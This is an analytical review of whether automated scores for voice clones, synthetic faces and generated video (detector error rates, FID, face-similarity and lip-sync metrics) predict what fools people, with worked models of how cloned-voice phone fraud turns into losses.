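Das and colleagues state the usual inference when they explain their measures for the 2020 voice-conversion contest: a high detector equal error rate (EER) indicates more human-like speech. A good argument supports this inference. A detector receives the same sound as a listener and can also pick up details too faint to hear. If it used every cue that people use, at least as well as they do, then people would notice nothing wrong in a clip that evaded it, and evading it would be harder than fooling a person.

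Even if that were true, it would not follow that speech a detector catches also fails to fool people. A detector may catch a clone because of a trace that nobody can hear, so the clone could still sound perfect. An evaluator who reports that detectors catch nearly all of a generator's clips therefore can't use this argument to conclude that people are safe from the clips.

The argument also holds only if detectors use all the cues that people use, and the 2020 contest suggests that they don't. The detector's EER had essentially no correlation with naturalness ratings for English targets, and only a weak one for foreign-language targets. With 31 entries for English targets, the true correlation could be as large as about 0.35 in either direction, but a strong relationship is ruled out. With 28 entries for foreign-language targets, a moderate relationship is still possible. When Das and colleagues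 used the detector's EER alongside three other automated measures to predict listeners' ratings, it made no significant contribution in any of their eight analyses.

An entry's success against the detector can differ widely from its success with listeners. The best evader in the first task had a detector EER of 62%, so the detector tended to rate its clips as more genuine than real recordings. Yet one version of MOSNet predicted that the same entry would sound the least natural of the 31, and verification software accepted only 6% of its clips as the target speaker. The eight entries that listeners found about as similar to their targets as real recordings had detector EERs from 19% to 44%.

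Das and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar vocoders caused the mismatch. The teams used ten types, many of them absent from the detector's training data. The researchers also say that fakes normally become much easier to detect once the training data includes examples of their kind. If so, retraining the detector could let it easily catch recordings that had evaded it, even though they would sound the same to listeners.

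### The same clips, 28 detectors

Accuracy varies widely between detectors on a current leaderboard run by the company Podonos. It ranged from 47.6% to 99.9% in the October 2026 results, reproduced in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026). Podonos keeps the correct labels private and scores every detector on the same 4,524 clips. Half the clips are real, and half come from about 25 speech generators, including ElevenLabs. The table gives seven of the 28 detectors, each at its default cutoff.

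| Detector | Real clips flagged as fake | Synthetic clips missed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Resemble DETECT-3B Omni | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| NII AntiDeepfake (open-source) | 0.4% | 58.6% |
| AASIST3 (open-source) | 6.3% | 98.4% |
| LCNN-LFCC (open-source) | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Almost every synthetic clip evaded AASIST3 and almost none evaded ARCAS, so an evaluator's conclusion would depend on which detector they used. A catch rate alone can also mislead, since LCNN-LFCC (last row) caught every fake by classifying every clip as fake. LCNN-LFCC is the same kind of detector as the one in the 2020 contest and was trained on the same collection.

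The best detector's error rate on this test fell from 1.95% in May to 0.07% in October. The clips were the same, so their ability to fool people can't have fallen too.

The top scores probably overstate how well the detectors work. Selvarajan and colleagues work for the company that ranked first, and most commercial vendors ran their own detectors and sent Podonos the results. The real speech comes from three public collections that developers may well have used in training. All of it is studio audio, and by the end of October Podonos had not published results for its phone-quality versions of the clips.

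### Better fakes or unfamiliar ones?

If new generators evade detectors because their speech has fewer flaws, evasion could still be a sign of realism. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, devised a way to separate this explanation from mere unfamiliarity. Write E(A→B) for the EER of a detector trained on collection A and tested on collection B. The rise in error when the detector moves from A to B splits into two parts:

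E(A→B) − E(A→A) = [E(B→B) − E(A→A)] + [E(A→B) − E(B→B)]

The first bracket is "hardness", or how much worse detectors do on B than on A when they are trained and tested on the same collection. The second is "difference", or how much worse they do when they are trained on one collection and tested on the other.

The researchers trained four detectors on ASVspoof 2019 and tested them on In-the-Wild, a set of real and fake recordings of 58 politicians and other public figures. Error rates rose by 30 to 78 percentage points. The detector with the 78-point rise got most of its rankings backwards. Hardness, meaning how difficult the new recordings are even for a detector trained on similar ones, contributed at most 0.1 points to the rise, and its contribution was slightly negative for three of the four detectors. Fakes that fooled one detector were therefore easy for another of the same design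 that had trained on similar recordings.

The method does find hardness where it should. When the researchers cut clips from eight seconds to a quarter of a second, leaving much less evidence, hardness accounted for 8 to 30 points of the increase. But a retrained detector may succeed by using a new shortcut, such as a difference in how the real and fake recordings reached the internet, so low hardness doesn't prove that the fakes contained flaws in the speech itself. It still shows that a detector's failure on a new generator isn't good evidence that the flaws have gone.

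Phone lines also raise error, mostly by changing the traces that detectors use into a form absent from their training data, rather than by erasing those traces through compression. The researchers sent fakes from the same generators as the training data through real telephone and internet-call systems. Error rose by 11 to 20 points, but in three of the four detectors, hardness accounted for less than one point of the increase. Only the smallest detector showed a substantial hardness effect, of about 7 points, which could mean that some of the evidence it needed had disappeared.

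### Recordings from real use

Detectors do much worse on material that people have come across online. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages, mostly from social media, that users had flagged as possibly AI-made. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three open-source detectors had AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00 on their original test data but 0.43 to 0.58 on this audio. The best commercial detector had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 89%, and it missed 16% of the fakes.

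Even the commercial figures may be too high, because of how Chandra and colleagues labelled the audio. When they couldn't trace a clip to a reliable source, they counted it as fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake. This rule kept human impersonators out of the fake group, but it also excluded untraceable fakes that had no audible flaws or got past the detectors, which are the fakes an evaluator of misuse most needs to know about. The researchers acknowledge that their labels are correlated with existing detectors.

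Later work finds similar drops. In *AUDDT*, accuracy fell almost to chance on SpoofCeleb, which is built from in-the-wild speech. *Fake Speech Wild* (2025), which collected real and fake speech from 128 accounts on four Chinese social media sites, also describes detectors losing accuracy outside their training conditions. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Audio Deepfake Detection with Modular Statistical Transformations*, Thani, Singh and Singh (2026) trained a detector that classified about 95% of clips correctly on the collection it was trained on. On another collection it classified about 63% correctly, even after they had adjusted it using unlabelled clips from that collection.

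These tests may already be out of date. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that several standard collections, including Deepfake-Eval-2024, contain no speech from the generators Dia2, Maya1 and MeloTTS.

### Do people and detectors miss the same fakes?

In the 2026 listening game, players judged 68.7% of clips correctly, and a detector judged 94.5% of the same clips correctly. Müller and Choong break the results down by type of generator. Players did worst on fakes from commercial services (61.3% caught), followed by those from autoregressive models, which build speech piece by piece (65.9%). The detector did worst on fakes from autoregressive models (83.7%) and diffusion models, which start from noise and refine it in steps (84.7%). It caught at least 90% of the fakes from every other type, including commercial services.

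Players and the detector both had trouble detecting speech from autoregressive models, so their errors overlap somewhat. But diffusion models evaded the detector better than commercial services did, even though commercial services fooled people most. More than a third of the commercial fakes passed as real with players, compared with fewer than a tenth with the detector, so an evaluator who relied on the detector would underestimate the risk from these services.

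The 94.5% warrants some caution because the detector's training data may have included speech from many of the generators used in the game. Müller and Choong built the detector in-house and trained it on public and internal data, and all the game's clips came from public collections. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells detectors. The paper describes the detector's performance as stable since 2021, when a detector reached 95.5%. That earlier figure is probably a poor baseline, because it closely matches the 95% from the version that could use the silence.

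In their paper on the 2021 game, Müller, Pizzi and Williams concluded instead that people and detectors struggle with the same types of fake. After removing the silence, they compared people's accuracy with the detector's on each of 13 generators and on real speech, and found an average gap of about ten percentage points. Both people and the detector were between 50% and 60% accurate on two advanced generators, while three others were easy for both. One generator was hard for the detector but not for people.

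Warren, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that people more often mistook fakes for real speech, while detectors more often flagged real speech as fake. Müller and Choong describe the errors in that study as complementary. The study had 1,212 Americans judge clips from three public collections. Three people heard each clip, and the majority judgment counted. The researchers also trained four kinds of detector on each collection and averaged their performance.

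Warren and colleagues' counts for the 1,700 fakes from one collection, ASVspoof 2021, allow a more exact test:

| | Detectors caught it | Detectors missed it |
|---|---|---|
| People caught it | 977 | 170 |
| People missed it | 447 | 106 |

People missed 106 of the 276 fakes that got past the detectors (38%) and 447 of the 1,424 that the detectors caught (31%). The correlation between human and detector misses is only about 0.06, so the two are nearly unrelated. People did slightly worse than usual on the fakes that detectors missed, whereas they would have done better if the errors were complementary. With only three listeners per clip, chance will have hidden some of the relationship, but the true correlation would have to be several times larger for detector evasion to be a useful guide to whether speech fools people.

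An evaluator who relied on the detectors would consider the 447 fakes in the lower left harmless, even though most listeners took them for human. The same evaluator would consider the 170 in the upper right dangerous. These make up 62% of the fakes that evaded the detectors, but most listeners recognised them as synthetic. When people explained how they had caught such fakes, they most often mentioned a robotic sound or poor audio quality, which are obvious flaws that the detectors missed.

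The two studies can both be right, because one compares averages for whole generators and the other compares single clips. People and detectors may both easily catch a poor generator's clips, so their averages agree even if they disagree about which of a good generator's clips sound suspicious. The 13 generators also ranged from trivially easy to very hard to catch, and came from the same collection the detector had trained on. In the 2020 contest, where the detector was tested on a different collection, even the averages didn't agree.

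Anyone can check this on newer speech, because Müller and Choong have released the player's and the detector's answers for all 35,532 judgments. Their paper compares the two only by family.

### When a detector score belongs in a risk estimate

A detector protects people only where someone has installed it. A grandmother who answers her phone at home may have nothing checking the call. In that case, her risk depends on whether she believes the cloned voice and what she does in response, even if the best detectors would catch it.

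The score becomes relevant when a known detector screens a known channel. Das and colleagues consider a voice login with a detector in front of it, so an impostor has to get past both. Without the detector, the login accepted 100% of clips from one entry in the 2020 contest and 99.75% from another. The detector's equal error rate was 44% on the first entry and 2% on the second, so adding it would have left the login exposed to the first but largely safe from the second.

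A detector's usefulness in a call centre also depends on who acts on its result. In one arrangement that Warren and colleagues describe, a detector screens callers automatically and can end the call. In another, an employee decides, perhaps with a detector's advice. A detector that advises employees helps only if they trust its warnings, and false alarms can reduce that trust. If a bank takes 100,000 calls a day and ten of them use cloned voices, a detector that flags 2.5% of real callers would raise about 2,500 false alarms a day while catching at most ten impostors. A detector that flags 0.1% of real callers would still raise about 100.

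A rough estimate of the share of attempts that a detector stops is

share stopped = c × h × a

where c is the share of attempts that pass through the detector, h is the share of those that it catches, and a is the share of its warnings that lead someone to block the caller. If c is 20%, h is 95% and a is 80%, the detector stops about 15% of attempts. If a new generator cuts h to 60%, it stops about 10%. That is a serious change for the institutions that use the detector, but total exposure rises only from 85% to 90% of attempts, because most attempts never met a detector in the first place.

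To estimate h, an evaluator needs to run the detector that is in use, at its working cutoff, on audio that has passed through the real channel. The estimate will go out of date whenever the vendor retrains the detector. An unreleased generator is likely to do well against existing detectors simply because it is new, so a developer could test it before and after giving detector makers sample clips to train on. If h recovers after retraining, the early evasion came from unfamiliarity, and the developer can reduce that part of the risk by sharing samples before release.

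## Synthetic faces and video: do the same gaps appear?

Most of the gaps found for voices also appear for images and video. The best-known realism score for images often ranks generators differently from how people rank them, and lip-synchronisation scores correlate only weakly with viewers' ratings. One video detector ranks generators in almost the reverse order of how easily people spot their fakes. Face-recognition similarity may do better, but few researchers have compared it with viewers' judgements. Images also show clearly that a score for a generator's typical output can fail to predict whether people will believe the one fake a deceiver would choose.

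### Scoring a whole collection of images

Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones, usually 50,000 of each. Inception, a network trained to name the objects in photographs, turns each image into 2,048 numbers. For any one of these numbers, let m₁ and s₁ be its mean and standard deviation across the real images, and m₂ and s₂ the same for the generated images. The distance is then

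(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

A lower FID is better. The full formula also compares how the 2,048 numbers vary together, so a generator scores worse if its images are less varied than real ones, even if each image looks perfect. A video version, FVD, applies the same idea to features from a video network, as *FacEDiT* (2025) explains.

*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) compared FID with the human error rate, the share of real and fake images that people misjudge. At 50%, people can't tell the two apart. Across six sets of generated faces, the rank correlation between FID and human error was −0.03, where −1 would be ideal. That result depends heavily on one strange value, an FID of 131.7 for the faces that fooled people most. It was the worst FID of the six, although those faces did nearly as well as the best set on two related scores. If their FID had been the lowest instead, the correlation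 would have been −0.89.

The same study includes a more informative comparison of one generator, StyleGAN, at two settings. One setting kept the faces closer to the average and so less varied. At that setting, people took 28.4% of the fakes for real, compared with 18.5% at the other, but the FID was worse, at 13.8 rather than 4.4.

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) provides much stronger evidence, with 207,000 judgments from over 1,000 people on images from 41 generators. FID had no strong correlation with how often people misjudged the images in any of the three collections of larger images, one of which contained faces. It tended to favour GANs, an older type of generator, over diffusion models, whose images people usually found more realistic. The researchers tested whether a lack of variety explained the diffusion models' worse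 scores and found that it didn't.

The main problem was the Inception network. Stein and colleagues mapped which parts of a portrait affected the distance and found that they were typically outside the face. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images, largely restored agreement with people's judgments. As with speaker embeddings, the score's usefulness depends on the network used to compute it.

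### Does the face look like the right person?

Face-recognition similarity is the visual counterpart of SIM. It is calculated in the same way, but from face embeddings, often made by the ArcFace network.

The best evidence that similarity scores predict human judgment comes from *Arc2Face* (2024), whose generator had the highest scores in the paper's comparison. Fifty people compared its images with the runner-up's for 30 faces and chose the one that looked more like the original. They strongly preferred Arc2Face, which matched the scores' ranking. But they compared only two systems, and they did not have to judge whether an image really showed the same person.

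*PerFace* (2025) points out that recognition networks aren't optimised to measure how alike face-swapped images look. It instead trains a network on the judgments of 18 people, who compared swapped faces in groups of three. There seems to be no equivalent of VIPBench for faces to show how many viewers would accept a face with a given score.

Training a generator to raise the similarity score causes the same problem for faces as for voices. *LAFR* (2025), a paper on restoring damaged portraits, reports that training on ArcFace similarity improved the ArcFace score but made the images worse on other automated measures. It attributes this to ArcFace learning to ignore lighting, pose and texture. *FSGANv2* (2022), a paper on a face-swapping system, measures similarity with a different network from the one used in training, which is a sensible precaution.

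### Do the lips match the words?

Most lip-synchronisation scores come from SyncNet, a network that produces one embedding for a stretch of speech and another for the mouth movements. LSE-D is the distance between the two embeddings, so lower is better. For LSE-C, the software shifts the sound up to ten steps earlier or later and measures the distance each time. LSE-C is the gap between the smallest of these distances and their median. A large gap means one alignment fits much better than the rest.

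*VoiceCraft-Dub* (2025) found only a weak correlation between LSE-D and the average rating that five people gave the lip movements in each clip. *A Comparative Study of Perceptual Quality Metrics for Audio-driven Talking Head Videos* (2024) tested three SyncNet scores against viewers' choices between clips. Only the score that estimates the delay between sound and picture was even moderately effective.

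The problem is partly that the scores change with things viewers don't care about. Shifting the face slightly in the frame changes both LSE-C and LSE-D, according to *Audio-Visual Speech Representation Expert for Enhanced Talking Face Video Generation and Evaluation* (2024). *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation* (2025) reports that the scores also change with file encoding when viewers notice no difference, and that some generators score much better than real video.

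All of these studies asked people about lip movements or video quality, not whether they believed the video. A viewer who noticed poor synchronisation might blame the connection, as players of the trivia game blamed a bad recording.

### People and detectors on the same pictures

The early comparisons found that people and detectors made different mistakes. Korshunov and Marcel (2020), in *Deepfake detection*, sorted 60 face-swap videos by eye into five levels of difficulty and showed them, along with 60 originals, to people at their research institute. Viewers recognised 71.1% of the fakes in the "easy" group and 24.5% of those in the hardest. Two types of detector, nearly perfect on the collections they had been trained on, struggled most with fakes that people found easy. (The researchers describe people as confused by good fakes 75.5% of the time, but this includes those who answered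 "I do not know".)

A much larger study, *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh et al., 2022), compared 15,016 participants with a leading detector. The two were about equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. Altering the videos to disrupt how people see faces made participants less accurate but had little effect on the detector. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) lists the accuracies as 66% for people, 65% for the detector and 73% for people who had seen the detector's answer. The detector's answers could improve people's accuracy only because it was right about some videos they had misjudged.

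Whether people or detectors do better depends on the material and the detector. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking Illusions*, found that all five of their detectors outperformed people on the same 40 videos. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, got opposite results for still and moving faces. On portraits generated by StyleGAN2, 2,203 students were 49% accurate and a detector was 97% accurate. On face-swap videos, 1,901 students were 63% accurate and a different detector was 49% accurate. That detector called 86% of the real videos fake and had not been trained on videos from that collection, so the contrast may reflect differences between the detectors more than differences between still and moving images.

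The detector caught 97% of the fake portraits, yet students judged 69% of them real, slightly more than the 67% of real photographs they judged real.

The best evidence on current video generators is from Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*. They gave nine generators the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips of events such as wars and floods, and had them generate what might have happened next. Twenty reviewers labelled the clips "real", "generated" or "uncertain". The table compares their answers with three detection methods: the average of seven conventional detectors; Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model asked whether each clip was real; and Skyra-RL, a model trained to spot generated video. The column for the seven detectors gives AUC, and the last two columns give the average of the accuracy on real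 and on generated clips. For all three, 50% is chance.

| Generator | People who answered "generated" | Seven detectors | Gemini | Skyra-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 40.7% | 47.5% | 54.3% | 74.8% |
| Kling | 45.1% | 48.8% | 60.1% | 81.4% |
| HappyHorse | 55.9% | 49.1% | 62.5% | 81.2% |
| Runway | 59.7% | 43.9% | 67.8% | 81.1% |
| Hailuo | 63.0% | 54.0% | 59.9% | 56.1% |
| LTX | 64.6% | 57.3% | 74.5% | 76.9% |
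| Wan2.2 Lightning | 66.6% | 54.2% | 61.6% | 60.7% |
| Wan2.2 | 67.5% | 50.9% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| OmniWeaving | 75.8% | 56.1% | 66.6% | 52.1% |
| Rank correlation with people | – | 0.73 | 0.53 | −0.70 |

The correlations in the last row were calculated from the published percentages. With nine generators, a correlation much weaker than 0.7 could easily be due to chance. Even so, Skyra-RL, the most accurate of the three overall, did best on Kling, which people found second hardest, and worst on OmniWeaving, which they found easiest.

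Much of Skyra-RL's accuracy came from a shortcut. It received the time of each frame as text and tended to classify a clip as generated if the last frame came at exactly five seconds. When Liang and colleagues replaced the times with frame numbers without changing the images, its accuracy fell from 69.5% to 54.9%. Silence at the start of clips was a similar shortcut in ASVspoof 2019.

The seven conventional detectors rank the generators more like people do, but they barely distinguish fakes from real clips. For four of the nine generators, their average AUC is below 50%, meaning they tended to rate real clips as more likely to be fake than the fakes.

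Liang and colleagues conclude that videos that mislead people are also difficult for detectors. Their clip-level results support this mainly for Gemini. It caught 34.3% of the 633 fakes that five reviewers in a row called real, compared with 49.9% of ordinary clips from the same mix of generators. Skyra-RL's catch rate fell only from 66.3% to 63.0%, and the seven detectors' average AUC from 49.5% to 47.5%. Gemini may use some of the same cues as people, which would make it a better stand-in for viewers than a specialised detector, though an imperfect one, since it still caught a third of the clips that fooled all five reviewers.

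### How often current fakes pass

The reviewers mistook 22.8% of the real clips for generated ones. Given that false-alarm rate, d′ ranges from about 0.5 for Seedance 2.0 to 1.4 for OmniWeaving, so people could distinguish even the best generator's clips from real footage to some extent. However, the reviewers were hardly ordinary viewers, since each made roughly 2,700 judgments. The clips were also all silent.

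Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested 87 untrained people on 18 real and 18 generated videos made with Veo 3, LTX Video and Wan VACE. Overall accuracy was 60%. Viewers identified 79% of the generated videos that started from a still image but only 43% of those made from text alone. They also called 36% of the real videos fake, so the d′ for the text-only videos is 0.2. With six clips per method, a different selection might have changed the ranking of the methods.

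Unlike the voice clones in Lavan and colleagues' tests, synthetic portraits can seem more real on average than genuine ones. For *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT create a fictional counterpart to each of 96 real portraits, then adjusted settings such as brightness and blur to match the originals. The 110 participants were right 43% of the time and called the synthetic faces real more often than the genuine ones (average d′ = −0.50).

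### The average fake and the chosen one

These accuracy figures are hard to compare because some researchers test whatever the generator produces and others pick the best outputs. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, reports 54% accuracy among 165 users on carefully chosen Midjourney images. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) screened videos from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney for realism and used a pilot test to help choose the final set. By contrast, Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, used unselected StyleGAN2 portraits, and people still did only slightly better than chance.

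Selecting the fakes is realistic, since a deceiver would do the same. FID can't measure the resulting risk, because a generator with a worse (higher) FID can produce more convincing pictures once the best are selected. In an invented example, generator A draws people of all ages in many different places. Its FID is 5, but every face has slightly mismatched eyes, and 40% of viewers accept any given picture as real. Generator B, with an FID of 60, draws only grey-haired men against plain walls. Nobody accepts 95% of its pictures because they are so distorted, but viewers accept the other 5% of its pictures 90% of the time.

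Someone who wants a single portrait for a fake recruiter's profile can make 50 pictures with B and throw away the failures. The chance of getting at least one good picture is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. B is therefore more dangerous for this purpose, even though A has the better FID and a higher average fooling rate (40%, compared with 4.5% for B).

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, measured the effect of selection in an experiment with 50,444 participants. They chose 450 images from more than 3,000, leaving out any that looked obviously artificial. In 35 of 39 cases, the chosen image was harder to identify as AI-generated than the average newly generated image of the same scene. The advantage was roughly 8 to 19 percentage points.

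Liang and colleagues' data show how much selection could matter for video. On average, reviewers called generated clips real 33.9% of the time. The researchers took the 1,080 clips that three reviewers had all called real and showed each to two more people, who both called it real in 633 cases. That means between 59% and 79% of the answers in this second round were "real", compared with 71.9% for real footage, so the selected fakes passed about as often as real video. Even the four open-source generators, whose clips people caught 69% of the time, supplied 119 of the 633.

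The second round is important because some clips get through the first by luck. An evaluator who picks the fakes that viewers found most convincing, then reports those same viewers' ratings, will overstate the risk. One group should choose the fakes and another should judge them, and the evaluator should report how many attempts the first group chose from.

### Known faces and live calls

Knowing a face could help a viewer notice errors in a synthetic image of it. Kramer and colleagues point out that it could also make errors harder to notice, because people who know a face are used to seeing it vary between photographs. They tested this with 115 people and pictures of 100 celebrities, most of them Hollywood actors, and concluded that viewers can't distinguish the synthetic images from real photographs.

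A still picture of an actor is very different from a video of a colleague whose expressions and habits a viewer has watched for years. In at least one voice experiment, friends and strangers rated the same clones, but none of the face and video studies described here included a comparable test.

Live calls are an even larger gap, although fraudsters already use fake video calls. All of these experiments used still images or finished recordings, and most told viewers to look for fakes. The survey in *Diverse Misinformation* gave no such warning, and its participants were 51% accurate, 15 points below those in Groh and colleagues' study, though the studies may have differed in other ways. In a live call, the generator has to respond at once and the deceiver can't discard a bad attempt, which should make fakes easier to catch. But viewers may blame flaws on a poor connection, and they also have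 to follow the conversation. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to show real and synthetic callers over the same call software, to viewers who know the person shown and have a reason to be on the call other than spotting fakes.

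## From a fooled listener to a completed fraud

After a cloned voice fools a listener, the caller still has to persuade them to pay, and the payment still has to go through. Similarity, naturalness and detector scores mostly bear on whether the listener believes the voice, and there seems to be no public evidence linking higher scores to larger losses. In experiments that recorded what people did, warnings and the caller's story clearly affected how many complied, but the effect of the voice was weak or too uncertain to estimate.

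### The chain from call to loss

For a phone fraud to succeed, the fraudster has to call someone, that person has to answer, believe the caller and do what the caller asks, and nobody must stop the payment. Expected losses are a product of these steps:

losses = n × a × b × c × s × v

Here n is the number of calls, a is the share that someone answers, b is the share of people answering who believe the caller, and c is the share of those believers who send money. Finally, s is the share of payments that nobody stops, and v is the average payment. The table works through an example with invented rates.

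| | Starting case | More convincing clone | Ten times the calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Answered (30%) | 3,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Believed (60%, or 70% with the better clone) | 1,800 | 2,100 | 18,000 |
| Sent money (5% of believers) | 90 | 105 | 900 |
| Payment not stopped (50%) | 45 | 52.5 | 450 |
| Loss at $4,000 each | $180,000 | $210,000 | $1,800,000 |

If a better voice clone convinces 70% of listeners instead of 60%, losses rise by about 17%, while making ten times as many calls raises them tenfold. Banks could more than offset the better clone by stopping 60% of the payments instead of 50%, which would cut losses by 20%.

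If 60% of people already believe the caller, even a perfect clone could raise losses by at most two-thirds, because belief can't exceed 100%. Clone quality matters far more when belief starts low, since going from 5% to 60% would multiply losses by twelve. By this reasoning, a generator that makes hopeless imitations passable adds more risk than one that makes good imitations excellent, even if the similarity score rises equally in both cases.

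### Why the steps depend on each other

The formula is exact if each rate is measured among the people who got through the earlier steps. It gives a wrong result when an evaluator changes one rate and assumes the others stay the same.

Suppose that half of the people who answer are trusting and half are wary. Of the trusting people, 90% believe the caller and 40% of those believers pay. Of the wary people, 30% believe and 10% of those believers pay. Overall, 60% believe and 19.5% pay. Now suppose a better clone raises belief among the wary people to 50% and changes nothing for the trusting ones. Overall belief rises to 70%, as in the table, but the share who pay rises only to 20.5%. Losses go up by 5% instead of 17%, because the new believers seldom pay.

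Some people also pay while still doubting the caller, which the formula leaves out. If d is the share of doubters who pay anyway, the share of answerers who pay is

b × c + (1 − b) × d

If 5% of listeners who believe the voice is real pay, and 1% of those who doubt it do, then raising the share who believe from 60% to 70% increases the number of payments by about 12%. A better clone adds less when more of the doubters would pay anyway.

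Extra calls can also bring diminishing returns, because a flood of calls attracts attention. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) placed test scam calls to 3,000 numbers at a university. Within three hours, one of its schools had identified the calls as a scam, and it later emailed a warning to its staff. The university's phone office also began blocking calls that day because they were tying up its lines. A fraudster who spreads calls over many organisations would be harder to notice, but the tenfold increase in the table is still an upper estimate unless the extra calls reach people who are easier to deceive.

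Clone quality can also affect the number of calls. A fraudster who can't imitate a particular daughter has little reason to call her parents pretending to be her. Once a passable imitation is easy to make, more people may attempt that fraud, and losses would rise even if each call were no more likely to succeed than existing scams.

### Experiments that measured what people did

Most listening tests measure only whether listeners are fooled. Bhatti and colleagues, for example, used the openings of scam calls but asked listeners only to label the voices. A few researchers have also recorded whether people complied.

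Tu and colleagues came closest to real conditions. In March 2017, they called the work phones of university employees who did not know about the study. Recorded messages asked for the last four digits of the person's Social Security number, and the software recorded that someone had pressed keys but not which ones. The researchers tested ten versions of the call, sending each to 300 randomly chosen numbers.

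Most calls went to voicemail. Of the 3,000 people, 256 continued past the opening message and 148 entered at least one digit. The researchers excluded those who said in a short follow-up survey that the call hadn't convinced them, and classed the remaining 111 people, or 3.7% of the 3,000, as "possibly tricked". Some of them may have entered false numbers.

In one comparison that used the same words for both voices, a recorded human voice tricked 6 of 300 people and a synthetic voice tricked 2 of 300. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the counts are compatible with the human voice being anywhere from slightly less effective to about fifteen times as effective. If the true rates were 2% and 0.67%, the researchers would have needed about 1,160 calls with each voice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The synthetic voice was also an ordinary text-to-speech voice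 from 2017 that imitated nobody, so the result is very weak evidence about present-day clones.

The caller's story made a clearer difference. With the same kind of synthetic voice and the same area code, 21 of 300 people fell for a message that claimed to come from an office at their own university, compared with 6 of 300 for one that claimed to come from the tax authority. Tu and colleagues report a wider gap, 39 of 600 against 3 of 600, but those groups also saw different area codes. No measure of the audio could have predicted this difference, because the messages differed in who the caller claimed to be and why they were calling.

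*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested calls in which software held the whole conversation. The researchers paid 240 people to play the secretary of an invented company. Participants knew they were in a study, but not that the callers were automated or that any caller was hostile. Each took three calls, and in one of them the caller tried to obtain confidential information about the company or the secretary. All the information was made up.

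The study compared four groups of 60, and each group received a stronger warning than the last about giving out information. The table's counts are derived from the published reasons for each failed attempt.

| Instructions to the participants | Disclosed confidential information |
|---|---|
| Behave professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Secretaries should not disclose sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
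| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| The company has already suffered attacks by phone | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The same system made all the calls, so voice quality didn't cause the drop from 77% to 33%. The researchers ran the groups one after another and didn't assign people to them at random, but differences between the groups are unlikely to explain such a large drop. An evaluator who measured only the voices would have rated the risk the same for all four groups.

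Many people also complied without believing that the caller was human. When the researchers revealed that the callers were AI, 82% of participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. At least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed information must have been among them, even if everyone who hadn't realised also disclosed something. Hindsight probably inflates the 82%, and role-players with nothing to lose may not care whether a caller is a machine. Still, the callers apparently didn't need to sound human. A company might well use an automated caller for legitimate business, so a person can recognise the voice as synthetic and still believe the story.

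Participants who rated the voices as more realistic were somewhat more likely to have disclosed information, with a correlation of 0.195. Figueiredo and colleagues infer that better voices could significantly raise success rates. This weak correlation is limited evidence for that inference, particularly because participants rated the voices after the calls and after learning about the AI. Someone who has just given away a password has a reason to remember the voice as convincing. The ratings also covered all three calls, not just the hostile one.

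Of the 116 people who didn't disclose anything, 48 put the caller off, for example by suggesting an email or a transfer to a colleague. They could do this without deciding whether the voice was real. A rule that sends every such request for information through a second channel protects people however good the clone is.

The 52% overall disclosure rate isn't comparable to the 3.7% in Tu's study, because Figueiredo and colleagues counted only people who had answered all their calls, whereas Tu and colleagues counted every number they dialled. Among the 256 people who continued past Tu's opening message, 43% were possibly tricked, but they had already shown some willingness to go along. Figueiredo's experiment had no human callers for comparison, so it can't show whether automated calls succeed more or less often than ordinary ones. Its clearest implication for losses is that scammers could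 make many such calls, since each attempt cost about 39 cents and needed no person to make it.

The University of Cincinnati's *UC research* describes a study that connects machine-measured voice similarity with money. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher, used voice recognition techniques to compare the timbre of speakers and listeners. In more than 7,000 pitches on the television programme *Shark Tank*, people were more persuasive when they sounded like the investors they were addressing. In over 2,000 crowdfunding campaigns, those with voices closer to the average of the target population raised more. Neither the investors nor the donors were taking part in an experiment. Hyun then ran four experiments with advertisements, in which participants placed more trust in voices that sounded similar or familiar.

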